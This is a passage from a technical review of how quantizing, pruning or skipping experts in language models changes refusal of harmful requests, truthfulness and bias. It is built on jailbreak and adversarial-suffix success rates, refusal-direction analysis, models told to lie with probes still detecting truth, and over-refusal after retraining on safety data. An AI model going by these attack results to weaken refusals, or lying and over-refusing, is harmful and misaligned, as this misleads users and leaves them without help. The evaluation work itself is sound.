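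A text-quality check could easily miss such effects. With half the real error, Llama predicted text almost as well as before, but its compliance with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 points. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, found that different 3- and 4-bit methods tend to do badly on the same ordinary texts, with an average correlation of 0.82. Refusal is less predictable, since methods that do badly on the same texts can change refusal in different directions.

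Kaya also measured how far the activations lay along the refusal direction just before a reply, which Kadadekar's comparison of directions leaves out. Real rounding moved Qwen's activations toward compliance and Llama's toward refusal, as expected. But activations in some Qwen builds moved almost as far without the model complying more, and doubling Llama's error moved its activations toward compliance even though the model complied least of all. Position along the refusal direction is therefore not a reliable warning either.

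### Which refusals are most likely to change

Quantization is most likely to turn a refusal into an answer when the original model nearly complied. Researchers describe how close the model was with a margin m, such as the log-probability of a token that opens a refusal minus that of a token that opens an answer. The model refuses when m is positive, but if m is near zero, a small disturbance can change the outcome.

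Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) studied 16 models in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*. According to Kaya, they found that quantization shrinks margins instead of merely adding random noise, and that it affects some kinds of decision more than others. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) gives their formula as

m′ = cm + b

where m′ is the margin after quantization and c is usually below 1. Shrinking alone changes no decision, since a margin of 0.5 with c = 0.8 becomes 0.4 and stays positive. But if b is -0.5, the new margin is -0.1 and the refusal is lost. A negative b pushes every decision toward compliance, which can produce a shift, while random noise pushes decisions both ways and produces churn.

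*Sirius-Tiamat* tests this, though not on refusals, in a small model that makes each decision in a single pass. The formula works less generally there, but decisions with small margins were still the most likely to change.

*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) instead treats quantization as random noise that averages to zero. This noise mostly makes existing mistakes more frequent, because the model's closest alternative is usually a mistake it already makes sometimes. The paper tests this on agents that call software tools. At full precision, Gemma-4 invented plausible but nonexistent tools 649 times, while Qwen-3.6 did so only 9 times. Quantization made this error more frequent in Gemma.

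Something similar may have happened to SmolLM3-3B, the weakest of Prasad and Pal's nine models before quantization. Its attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. A model with many borderline refusals could lose a lot of them even to random noise.

Random noise fits the high churn in Kaya's results well, but it can't explain the two shifts. If only the size of the noise mattered, a mirrored error would have the same effect as the real one. Explaining the shifts requires something that depends on the particular error, like the b in Wu and colleagues' formula.

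### Damage to the chat format

Chat models use special markers to separate the user's messages from their own. *Quantization Breaks the Format* (2026), presented at EMNLP, examines how quantization affects this structure. Park, Kim and Lee tested GGUF builds with replies that had already begun to comply. According to Kaya, the failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models.

Kaya found a different format problem at 4 bits. In 10.5% of replies to 200 harmless prompts, the MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B failed to end its reply and went on to write an invented user message. The rate was still 8.5% after Kaya converted the rounded weights back to a 16-bit format, so the cause is in the weights, not the software that runs them. The same build showed no significant shift toward harmful replies, so a test of refusal alone would have missed the problem.

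### What would reconcile the audits

Kadadekar and Kaya both tested Llama 3.2 3B in formats with the same names, but their results differ sharply:

| Format | Kadadekar, change in refusal | Kaya, change in compliance with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| AWQ | -22.7 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | -20.9 | -5.2 |
| Q4_K_M | at most 2.7 either way | +2.5 |

Kadadekar and Kaya agree that Q4_K_M changes little, but they disagree on the direction of GPTQ's effect. Kadadekar's GPTQ build refused much less often, while Kaya's complied less often.

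Kadadekar and Kaya both tested AWQ and GPTQ, but their studies differ in several ways. They made the files with different software, and different calibration can give the same format a different rounding error. Kadadekar combined direct requests with jailbreaks, while Kaya's free replies were all to jailbreak prompts. This matters because each of Kaya's two shifts appeared in only one setting. Kadadekar's losses also seem to depend partly on keyword matching, while Kaya used a model judge.

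The software that ran the models may also matter. Kadadekar used different programs for GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ builds. If the reference version ran in another program or received its prompts in a slightly different chat format, some of the apparent loss could come from those differences. Llama 3.2 1B's BERTScore rose by more than 8 points, which hints at this, because rounding alone would not normally improve a model's answers that much. Kaya compared Q4_K_M with a 16-bit version in the same program and sent both identical tokens, which rules this problem out.

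The most useful next experiment would be to run both sets of AWQ and GPTQ builds on both sets of prompts, using the same software and judge. If Kadadekar's builds still lost their refusals while Kaya's kept theirs, the rounding error would be responsible. If the result changed with the prompts, software or judge, the disagreement would be about measurement. Testing several builds of one format, each made with different calibration texts, would show how much refusal varies by chance from build to build.

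Small samples also explain some of the disagreement. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, by Zhuang, Li and Fan, gives a formula showing that a comparison on 100 prompts with 18% churn can reliably detect only shifts of about 12 points or more. Such an audit could easily miss a change as large as Llama's. Chen and colleagues report larger declines for post-training methods than for quantization-aware ones, but some of the methods they tested also train the model, so their figures are hard to compare with the other audits'.

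Judging by the audits, rounding the weights to 8 bits rarely changes refusal much. Rounding to 4 bits often changes individual replies and sometimes raises or lowers the overall refusal rate, depending on the model and the build. Q4_K_M has the best record so far, but it has been tested on only a few models.

### Models above 14 billion parameters

The evidence on refusal after ordinary weight quantization comes mainly from small models. Kaya tested models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, Kadadekar tested models with up to about 7 billion, and Prosvirnin and colleagues tested models with up to 9 billion. Larger models might lose fewer refusals because fewer of their refusals are borderline, but we can't tell from these audits.

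*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* tests 11 much larger models, with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 1,894 prompts, but it rounds the key-value cache, not the weights. Refusal began to collapse at bit widths that differed by as much as four bits between model families, so no setting was safe for all of them. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%.

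Even 8 bits were not always enough for the cache. One 8-bit format, fp8_e5m2, changed 30.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's decisions by the paper's measure, about 150 times as many as evenly spaced 8-bit levels did in simulation. The format uses five bits for a number's scale and only two for its digits, so it can represent just four values between 1 and 2. Both of these failures involve 7-billion-parameter models, so they are weak evidence about the largest ones.

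Other work on large models measures outcomes other than refusal. Chang and colleagues studied how well models of up to 70 billion parameters predict ordinary text. *The model you audit is not the model you ship* (Ferrara, 2026) describes bias tests of quantized models, including Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B. It remains largely unknown whether 4-bit weights change refusal in models of this size.

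## Does pruning weaken refusal, and does retraining restore it?

Pruning removes some weights completely, whereas rounding changes nearly every weight a little. Its effect on refusal depends on what is removed. Deleting a tenth or a fifth of the individual weights changes many replies but doesn't consistently lower the refusal rate, while deleting whole layers from small models lowers it sharply. Retraining a pruned model can bring refusals back, but the model may also learn to refuse harmless requests if its training data contains such refusals.

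### Removing 10% to 30% of the weights

In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) deleted the smallest 10% or 20% of the weights in six chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They conclude that compression systematically weakens refusal. Their main evidence is "safety erosion", the share of 100 harmful prompts that the original model refused and the pruned model answered.

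That measure leaves out changes in the other direction. Subtracting it from the churn, which Li and colleagues also report, gives the prompts that only the pruned model refused (in percentage points):

| Model | Refusals lost at 20% | Refusals gained at 20% | Shift at 20% | Shift at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14 | 10 | -4 | +2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 | 4 | +2 | +3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10 | 12 | +2 | 0 |
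| Mistral 7B | 7 | 5 | -2 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 2 | -5 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 7 | +3 | +2 |

At 10% pruning, no model refused less often overall. The largest drop at 20% comes from seven lost refusals and two gained ones, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 18% of the time. The refusal detector was also crude, because it counted any reply containing a word such as "illegal", "dangerous" or "harmful" as a refusal, and harmful answers can contain those words too. The study is good evidence that pruning changes which prompts a model refuses, but not that it systematically reduces refusal.

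An older result suggests that light pruning can strengthen refusal. In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) used Wanda to prune the attention layers of three 7-billion-parameter models, then tested them on 225 harmful tasks, each placed in ten jailbreak prompts. Removing 20% of the attention weights raised Llama 2 Chat's refusal rate by an average of 8.5%, but removing 30% left it less resistant than the original model. Vicuna improved moderately and Mistral hardly at all. Mistral had refused the least before pruning, so Hasan and colleagues conclude that pruning helps only models with good safety training.

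They suggest that pruning makes a model focus more on the harmful request and less on the jailbreak text around it. In Llama 2 Chat, attention among the tokens of the harmful task peaked at 20% pruning, and so did refusal. But the benefit almost disappeared when they put AdvBench requests into the same jailbreaks. The original model refused 5,699 of 5,720 prompts, and the best pruned version refused 5,706.

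The study also includes no harmless requests written like jailbreaks. Kaya's quantized Llama model complied with fewer jailbreaks but refused more harmless prompts written in that style, and the pruned Llama may have done the same.

Later support for the pattern that Hasan and colleagues found is indirect. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) pruned weights specifically to reduce harmful output, which raised refusal in aligned models and lowered it in models without alignment training. Ordinary pruning doesn't target those weights, so it may not have the same effect.

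### Removing half of the weights

At 50%, the results depend heavily on the model. von Rad and colleagues compared Wanda with SparseGPT, which also adjusts the surviving weights to compensate for the deleted ones. The table shows how much of the original's combined safety score each pruned model kept (in percent):

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda, any weights | 100.7 | 76.7 |
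| Wanda, 2:4 pattern | 95.7 | 89.3 |
| SparseGPT, any weights | 100.9 | 78.3 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 pattern | 99.1 | 92.3 |

Llama kept nearly all of its safety score even when it lost most of its other abilities. With Wanda's 2:4 pattern, its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 76.8% to 4.4%. Qwen lost about a quarter of its safety score when Wanda could delete any weights. It lost less with the 2:4 pattern, which hurt its general abilities more. Perhaps the weaker model produced fewer usable harmful answers. Across the study's 17 combinations of model and compression method, the correlation between retained performance and retained safety was -0.04.

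Tests of moral judgment can't replace tests of refusal either. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness in pruned models, but not refusal. Pruning with Wanda left Qwen2.5-7B's ethics score almost unchanged (83.8% before and 84.4% after), while Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 81.3% to 59.6% with the 2:4 pattern. On the safety scores, by contrast, Qwen lost more than Llama.

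### Calibrating on refusals

According to *Addition by Subtraction*, safety behavior can depend on a small share of a model's neurons, so it may matter a lot which weights a pruning method keeps. Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the size of its inputs on calibration data, then deletes the lowest-scoring weights first. Suppose a weight of 0.10 has inputs of size 1 in ordinary chat and size 6 in refusals, while a weight of 0.30 has inputs of size 1 in both. If the calibration data is ordinary chat, the weights score 0.10 and 0.30 and Wanda deletes the smaller one first, but if the data is refusals, they score 0.60 and 0.30 and it deletes the larger one first.

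Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this choice on Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct, removing half of the weights. One calibration set contained harmful AdvBench requests with Llama 2's refusals. The other contained ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, without safety-related prompts. They also tried magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights and uses no calibration data. The attack success rates on 100 other AdvBench requests were (in percent):

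| Model | Plain requests | Adversarial suffix | Altered sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original | 16 | 9 | 27.0 |
| Llama 2, Wanda with refusals | 17 | 13 | 26.0 |
| Llama 2, Wanda with ordinary instructions | 17 | 24 | 31.6 |
| Llama 2, magnitude pruning | 60 | 35 | 49.6 |
| Llama 3, original | 1 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3, Wanda with refusals | 1 | 4 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3, Wanda with ordinary instructions | 4 | 13 | 12.0 |

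An adversarial suffix is a string of text that an attacker optimizes to make the model comply. The plain requests and the altered-sampling tests in the table left out the markers that normally surround a user's message. This probably explains why even the original Llama 2 complied with 16% of plain requests.

Calibrating on refusals helped most against suffix attacks, roughly halving their success rate on Llama 2 and reducing it from 13% to 4% on Llama 3. It lowered average accuracy on five general tasks by less than 2 points. The test favors this approach because the calibration and test requests come from the same benchmark and the alternative calibration data contained no safety examples. Still, it is direct evidence that adding refusals to the calibration data protects refusal during pruning, which is untested for GPTQ and AWQ.

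The choice of calibration texts might matter even more for SparseGPT. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) varied these texts while removing 60% of Llama 3.1 8B's weights. Capability scores differed by up to 18.8 points with SparseGPT but only 4.4 with Wanda. One likely reason is that SparseGPT uses the texts both to choose which weights to remove and to adjust the rest. The paper did not measure refusal.

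### The refusal direction after pruning

Chhabra and Khalili also found a refusal direction in every compressed model. Removing or adding it changed refusal much as it did in the uncompressed models that Arditi and colleagues tested.

Pruning changed the refusal direction much more than quantization did. Its cosine similarity to the original direction was at least 0.99 in the quantized models but 0.34 to 0.90 in the pruned ones. Chhabra and Khalili argue that this shift explains why pruned models are less safe.

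Their own figures don't support this well. Llama 2 pruned with refusals resisted attacks better than the version pruned with ordinary instructions, even though its similarity was lower (0.35 compared with 0.54). The same was true of Llama 3, with similarities of 0.73 for refusals and 0.90 for ordinary instructions. Magnitude pruning moved Llama 2's direction about as far as Wanda with refusals did, but the model complied with 60% of plain requests instead of 17%. Some of the apparent movement may come from the method, which takes the most effective direction from any layer and token position. That position changed in most of the pruned models, so the comparison was between directions from different places in the network.

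Their proposed repair strengthens the original refusal direction in one layer of the pruned model. For each matrix W that contributes to the layer's output, it calculates

W_new = W + α r rᵀ W

where r is the original direction and α is 0.01 or 0.02. This multiplies the part of the output that lies along r by 1 + α‖r‖². If r has length 5 and α is 0.02, the factor is 1.5. The repair needs no training, although it fills in some of the zeros that pruning created.

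The improvement is partial. For Llama 2 pruned with ordinary instructions, the success rate of adversarial suffixes fell from 24% to about 14%. In the magnitude-pruned model, compliance with plain requests fell from 60% to about 48%, still three times the original model's rate. The Llama 3 results are harder to trust, because one reported reduction amounts to less than one reply out of 100. General accuracy changed by at most 2 points on each task, but Chhabra and Khalili did not test over-refusal, an important gap because the same amplification applies to harmless requests.

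### Skipping experts while the model runs

The software serving a mixture-of-experts model can also save computation time by sending each token to fewer experts than usual. Unlike making a pruned checkpoint, this doesn't shrink the file.

Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) tested nine such models in *SafeStart*, each with 7 to 57 billion total parameters. They kept about two thirds of the usual experts and used a jailbreak that forbids apologies and disclaimers. Harmful compliance rose significantly in three models, by 18.4 points in Qwen1.5-MoE, 9.5 in OLMoE and 6.6 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The rise in Qwen1.5-MoE was 13.6 points when measured with human labels. General knowledge scores in those three models fell by less than 2 points. Two other models, Moonlight and Qwen3, became safer.

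Nearly all of the damage arose while the model read the prompt and chose its first few tokens. Running every expert for just the prompt and the first token left at most 0.9 points of the increase. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that refusal depends heavily on how a reply opens.

Potraghloo and colleagues therefore use all the experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens, then switch to fewer. On 889 new requests, this method raised harmful compliance by 0.6 to 2.6 points, compared with 5.8 to 21.4 points when experts were skipped throughout. It kept at least 85% of the speedup in offline tests with batches of 8 and 32 requests. The method required no retraining, but it can't be used on a permanently pruned model because the parts it would need have been removed.

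### Removing whole layers

Layer removal did the clearest damage. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) pruned four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters by removing the layers that changed the activations least, measured by the cosine similarity between input and output. They then gave each model 100 unsafe and 100 harmless prompts from XSTest.

The originals refused between 66% and 97% of the unsafe prompts, and the pruned models between 29% and 51%. Pruning also made the models worse at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. Dhoka and colleagues report a balanced score B, the average of the refusal rate on unsafe prompts and the compliance rate on harmless ones. The gap between the two refusal rates is 2B - 1, which gives approximately (in percentage points):

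| Model | Layers removed | Gap in the original | Gap after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 of 16 | 66 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7 of 28 | 46 | 17 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4 of 24 | 48 | 14 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 2 of 16 | 70 | 45 |

A model that refused both kinds of prompt equally often would have a gap of zero.

Llama 3.2 1B allows a rough comparison between removing single weights and removing whole layers. In the study by Li and colleagues, deleting a fifth of its weights lowered refusal by 4 points. Deleting an eighth of its layers lowered refusal by at least 15 points, though the prompts and refusal detectors were different. One plausible reason for the larger drop is that zeroing scattered weights leaves every layer in place, while removing a layer gives the next one inputs that it never received in training.

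Larger models show a similar difference. Llama 3.1 8B kept 96% to 101% of its safety score after losing half its individual weights, but 86% after losing half its layers and then training to imitate the original. A version with narrower layers kept 84%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the public model with half the layers had no new alignment training after distillation.

The figures for small models also need some caution. Dhoka and colleagues searched the first 300 characters of each reply for 27 refusal phrases. One of them labeled 240 replies without seeing which model wrote them, and the phrase search agreed with 92% of the labels. But the search counts gibberish as a failure to refuse, and all four pruned models also lost nearly all of their ability to call software functions or solve mathematics problems. Some of the lost refusals may therefore have been replaced by useless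 replies rather than harmful ones.

### Healing with and without safety data

Dhoka and colleagues healed these models on six pools of examples. Five covered structured output, function calls, instruction following, mathematics and general requests, and the sixth, for safety, mixed harmful prompts with harmless instructions. The unpruned original generated the answers in every pool, so healing trained each pruned model to imitate it. Most runs used 1 million tokens, which a laptop graphics card can handle.

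Qwen2.5-1.5B shows how much the mixture matters. The original refused nearly all unsafe prompts but also half of the harmless ones. The table compares three ways of dividing the same number of tokens. The figures marked "about" follow from the balanced scores:

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 51% |
| Healed, one sixth safety data | about 99% | 59% |
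| Healed, roughly 5% safety data | about 68% | 9% |
| Healed, no safety data | 50% | 6% |

Healing with a full share of safety data restored both the original model's refusals and its over-refusal. Training on 4.48 million tokens instead of 1 million barely reduced the over-refusal, and the model still refused 52% of harmless prompts. Without safety data, the healed model rarely refused harmless prompts but answered half of the unsafe ones.

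A single score would hide this difference. The balanced score is (97 + 49) / 2 = 73% for the original and (50 + 94) / 2 = 72% for the model healed without safety data. An automatic planner left out safety data because it was optimizing for a higher sum of such scores. A medical chatbot and a public coding assistant might need very different balances, so a developer has to look at both refusal rates.

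The small share of safety data gave Qwen the widest gap between refusal rates on unsafe and harmless prompts, but this may not hold generally. In SmolLM2, a similar reduction in safety data changed refusal little, from 75% of unsafe and 21% of harmless prompts to about 73% and 19%. A different planned mixture lowered the rates to 43% and 8%. With 100 prompts of each kind, differences of a few points mean little, but Qwen's drop from 99% to 50% is far too large to be chance.

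Which layers are pruned may matter less than the retraining afterward, known as healing. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) found that, after 25% of layers were removed, healing nearly eliminated the differences between selection methods. Its own accuracy-based method kept 60.5% of performance, and selection by cosine similarity kept 59.6%. The choice mattered more when 50% of layers were removed, where the accuracy-based method kept 42.2% and cosine similarity kept 31.2%. These scores measure capability, so the same may not hold for refusal.

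A developer who retrains a pruned model should check the answers in the safety pool as carefully as the prompts. Dhoka and colleagues filtered out the original model's invalid function calls and wrong mathematics answers, but they describe no such filter for wrongful refusals. To restore refusal of harmful requests without copying the original's over-refusal, a developer would need to correct those refusals before training on them.

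## Truthfulness and bias after quantization and pruning

Compression can also affect honesty, a word that people use for several abilities: giving true answers, admitting when one doesn't know, and not asserting what one's own activations mark as false. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a model that repeats a common myth may give a false answer without lying, and a model that answers every question with "I don't know" asserts nothing false but is useless.

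Most studies of compressed models measure only whether the answers are true. The BBQ bias benchmark tests whether a model admits uncertainty, but only in one narrow setting, where the right answer to an ambiguous question is "unknown". Lying is the hardest to test because a researcher has to compare a model's replies with its internal state.

### True and false answers

Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, asked chat models to label simple statements as true or false, such as which country a city is in. They also negated the statements and joined pairs of them with "and" (accuracy in percent):

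| Model | Version | Plain | Negated | Joined with "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 97.2 | 93.2 | 95.0 |
| | AWQ, 4-bit | 95.1 | 91.8 | 90.4 |
| | GPTQ, 4-bit | 96.8 | 93.4 | 94.9 |
| | AQLM, 2-bit (weaker version) | 68.5 | 49.4 | 81.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Original | 96.3 | 93.3 | 91.8 |
| | AWQ, 4-bit | 94.1 | 90.4 | 73.7 |
| | GPTQ, 4-bit | 95.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Original | 98.0 | 97.2 | 96.7 |
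| | AWQ, 4-bit | 97.6 | 96.3 | 95.6 |
| | AQLM, 2-bit | 97.2 | 94.8 | 93.4 |

Rounding to 4 bits usually reduced accuracy only slightly, but Qwen's AWQ build lost 18 points on joined statements while its GPTQ build lost none. As with refusal, the effect depended on the particular build. At 2 bits, one version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama did no better than guessing on negated statements, while another got 92% of them right. The 70-billion-parameter model, a size for which evidence is rare, lost at most 3.3 points.

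TruthfulQA is harder because its questions invite popular misconceptions. The original Llama 3.1 8B picked the best answer from a list 38.6% of the time, compared with about 36% for the 4-bit builds and 31.9% for the better 2-bit one. When the models wrote their own answers, the 2-bit build scored higher than the original, but only because more of its replies were informative. The prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, and GPT-4o judged whether each reply was true and whether it was informative. The original's replies were true 60.1% of the time and informative 27.5% of the time, compared with 59.7% and 44.2% for the 2-bit build. The combined score multiplies the two rates, so it rose from 16.5% to 26.4%.

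DoLa, a decoding method that contrasts the predictions of different layers, raised the AWQ-quantized model's share of true replies from 59.6% to 60.8%, slightly above the original model's 60.1% without DoLa. DoLa helped the original model more, raising its share to 64.1%, so the gap between the two models grew from 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points.

von Rad and colleagues measured truthfulness more broadly, with questions from memory, fact-checking, detection of invented answers, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user to please them). They compared seven compression methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The quantized models kept 91% to 95% of the original's truthfulness score. Models that had lost half their weights kept 89% to 97% when the method could delete any weights, but 56% to 91% with the 2:4 pattern.

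These percentages are averages of ratios, which can exaggerate small changes. For Llama's AWQ build, the calculation is

(48.0/51.8 + 71.6/66.8 + 41.7/47.5 + 2.8/3.7) / 4 = 0.91

The last ratio, for sycophancy, accounts for most of the loss, although the underlying score fell by less than one point. The 56% figure for Llama pruned with Wanda's 2:4 pattern is more serious, because the model's accuracy on questions answered from memory fell from 51.8% to 13.0%.

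An ordinary quality check gives a developer some information about truthfulness but little about refusal. Retained performance on ordinary tasks correlated strongly with truthfulness, robustness and ethics (0.73 to 0.90), but was almost unrelated to safety. Its correlations with fairness (0.36) and privacy (0.33) were not significant. Task performance probably tracks truthfulness because both depend on what the model knows.

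### Lying on request

Fu and colleagues also put an instruction before each statement. Some instructions asked for honesty, some were neutral, and some told the model it was a dishonest assistant that always lies. Across 18 wordings, the models' answers were stable under the honest and neutral instructions, but the deceptive ones often made correct answers wrong. Yet probes trained on the quantized models' activations could still tell true statements from false ones. Fu and colleagues conclude that the models "know" the truth even when they give false answers.

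This comes closest to testing for lies, but a model that lies when told to is following an instruction, and full-precision models do that too. To attribute the lying to quantization, a researcher would have to show that the quantized model lies on instruction more often than the original. The probes support the narrower conclusion that information about truth remains in the activations after quantization.

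Pruning removes some of that information. In *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2025), much of the same team used Wanda to delete half the weights of Llama 3.1 8B. They then trained new probes on the pruned model's activations and tested them on topics left out of the probes' training. Because these probes were trained after pruning, their accuracy would have dropped little if the truth signal had only moved to another direction.

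For each layer, the team also calculated how well the activations separate true statements from false ones:

separability = variance between the two groups / variance within them

Suppose true statements average 1 and false ones average -1 along one dimension, with a variance of 0.5 within each group. The separability is 1/0.5 = 2. If pruning moves the averages to 0.5 and -0.5, separability drops to 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. In Llama 3.1 8B, the middle layers separated true from false statements best, and separability fell as pruning removed more weights.

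The obvious remedy was to prune those layers less, but this made most probes slightly worse than uniform pruning did. It took too many weights from the early layers, some of which have unusually high Wanda scores. An existing method, OWL, protects layers with many such outliers. The final remedy, TPLO, uses OWL's allocation for the first ten layers and the separability-based one for the rest, then shifts both so that half the weights still go. Average accuracy over 12 sets of statements was (in percent):

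| Probe | Original | Wanda | OWL | TPLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.1 | 77.8 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 82.2 | 55.2 | 57.3 | 60.2 |
| Difference of means | 90.2 | 74.9 | 78.0 | 79.3 |
| Truth and polarity directions | 93.2 | 85.6 | 87.8 | 87.9 |

TPLO recovers between a sixth and a third of the loss caused by Wanda pruning, but OWL already provides most of that gain. The choice of probe matters more. A probe that models truth and negation separately did better on the model pruned with Wanda alone than logistic regression did on the model pruned with TPLO.

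Fu and colleagues also report better TruthfulQA scores after adding examples to the calibration data. With TPLO, the share of best answers chosen rose from 29.5% to 30.8%, still well below the original model's 38.6%. They made those examples from TruthfulQA's own questions and correct answers, so even this small gain may not carry over to other questions. Overall, the experiments show that pruning makes a lie detector less reliable, which is different from making the model lie more.

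### Fewer "unknown" answers

*Quantization Undoes Alignment* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) tested whether quantized models still answer "cannot be determined" when a question doesn't give enough information. It used 12,148 ambiguous BBQ questions about age, gender, race, religion and social class. One might describe an old man and a young man in a phone shop and ask which of them is bad with technology. The model can choose either man or "cannot be determined".

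Three models answered every question five times at each of five precisions. Rath and Maliakkal called a question unbiased if the original never chose the stereotyped answer, and newly biased if the quantized build then chose it at least once. The table gives the share of unbiased questions that became biased, and the rise in perplexity:

| Model | Newly biased, 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Perplexity, 4 bits | 3 bits |
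|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 0.5% | 3.4% | 21.1% | +10.5% | +83.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | +2.8% | +10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 2.2% | 6.0% | +4.0% | +27.5% |

Chance probably explains little of the rise in biased questions at 3 bits, even though one stereotyped answer in five tries is enough to count a question as biased and sampling alone could produce that. Rounding to 8 bits barely changes a model, and it made fewer than 1% of questions biased. The paper's averages also imply that the newly biased questions got the stereotyped answer in about nine tries out of ten.

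Rath and Maliakkal argue that standard quality measures miss this change, and they report in their abstract that perplexity rises by less than 3% in 4-bit builds. But their table lists rises of up to 10.5% at 4 bits and 83% at 3 bits, which a developer would notice. A weaker version of their argument holds, because perplexity is a poor guide to which model has the problem. Qwen's perplexity rose more than Mistral's, yet its answers became biased on only about a third as many questions. Perplexity averages over every token of ordinary text, while the choice between "unknown" and a social group depends on a single letter.

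They also conclude that quantization makes models less likely to withhold judgment and returns them to stereotypes from pretraining. The first claim is well supported, since the share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1% at 3 bits. The second is doubtful. Stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%, so the remaining answers, which name the other group, must have risen from 6.1% to 12.7%. The lost "unknown" answers were split almost evenly between the stereotype and its opposite, which looks more like guessing than a return to stereotypes. Where a stereotype had been the usual answer, the quantized builds chose it less often (70.6% of the time, down from 95.8%).

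Mistral fits this explanation less well, because at 3 bits it chose the stereotyped answer more often than random guessing would, over a third of the time. It also had the fewest unbiased questions to begin with.

### What average scores hide

Lin and colleagues found no such decline when they used GPTQ on two Qwen2.5 models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 64.9% across their four TrustLLM measures at full precision and 63.3% at 3 bits, and the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 54.9% and 54.8%. The choice of models may explain part of the disagreement, since Qwen was also the most resistant family in the BBQ experiment. GPTQ's error correction may have helped too. But an average can stay level while many answers change in opposite directions, as happened with refusal.

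An average over social groups has the same weakness. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) compressed Llama 2 and Tülu 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The total BBQ bias score changed little, but with 8-bit rounding the larger Llama's score for age rose by 9.4 points while its score for combinations of race and gender fell by 1.2. AWQ had a similar effect (+10.6 and -1.5).

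The fairness results of von Rad and colleagues show how misleading a combined score can be. It averages three ratios, for stereotypes, for income predictions from personal records, and for preferences between social groups. Two builds of Llama 3.1 8B compare as follows:

| Version | Stereotypes | Income predictions | Group preferences | Fairness retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.7 | 69.7 | 48.8 | 100% |
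| AWQ | 79.0 | 5.7 | 45.8 | 67.5% |
| Wanda, 2:4 pattern | 55.4 | 60.1 | 60.4 | 93.5% |

The pruned model has a much better combined fairness score than the quantized one, although it did far worse on stereotypes. The quantized (AWQ) model's low total comes almost entirely from the income test, which is hard to interpret because the paper marks lower values as better but counts higher ones as better in the total. The pruned model improved on group preferences, probably because it no longer followed the instruction to pick a group, as von Rad and colleagues suggest.

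The pattern is clearer in the stereotype scores alone. All six quantized builds scored within 2 points of their originals, while the four models with 2:4 pruning lost 10 to 23 points.

The safety score also relies in part on a weak classifier. GPTQ models kept only 84% and 87% of their original safety scores, the lowest figures among the quantized models. For Llama, the drop came from jailbreak prompts, where the share of safe replies fell from 87% to 37%. The classifier judged those replies, and in a check against human labels it was right on only 8 of 13.

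### Gibberish that passes for harmless text

Xu and colleagues had already found a similar problem when testing toxicity. They gave compressed models prompts that tend to elicit hateful or abusive text and used classifiers to rate the output. As magnitude pruning removed more weights, toxicity scores fell almost to zero because the text was no longer readable language and the classifiers rated it as harmless.

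Suppose a model writes toxic text in 10% of its replies. After pruning, it writes gibberish 80% of the time, and 15% of its readable replies are toxic. Only 3% of all its replies (0.2 × 15%) are then toxic, so the pruned model looks safer than the original even though its readable replies are more often toxic. Researchers can catch this by reporting both the share of replies that are readable and the share of readable replies that are toxic.

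Xu and colleagues measured bias with multiple-choice tests, which don't depend on fluent writing. Bias stayed level or grew as pruning increased, except with magnitude pruning, where it changed erratically. Quantization to 8 or 4 bits largely preserved both toxicity and bias. At these precisions, a 7-billion-parameter Tülu model scored 55.3% to 57.8% on TruthfulQA, close to the original's 57.7%.

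Llama 2 predicted African American English less well than standard English, and neither pruning nor quantization narrowed the gap. Even with half its weights removed, the model predicted standard English better than the full model predicted African American English.

### A compressed model or a small one trained from scratch

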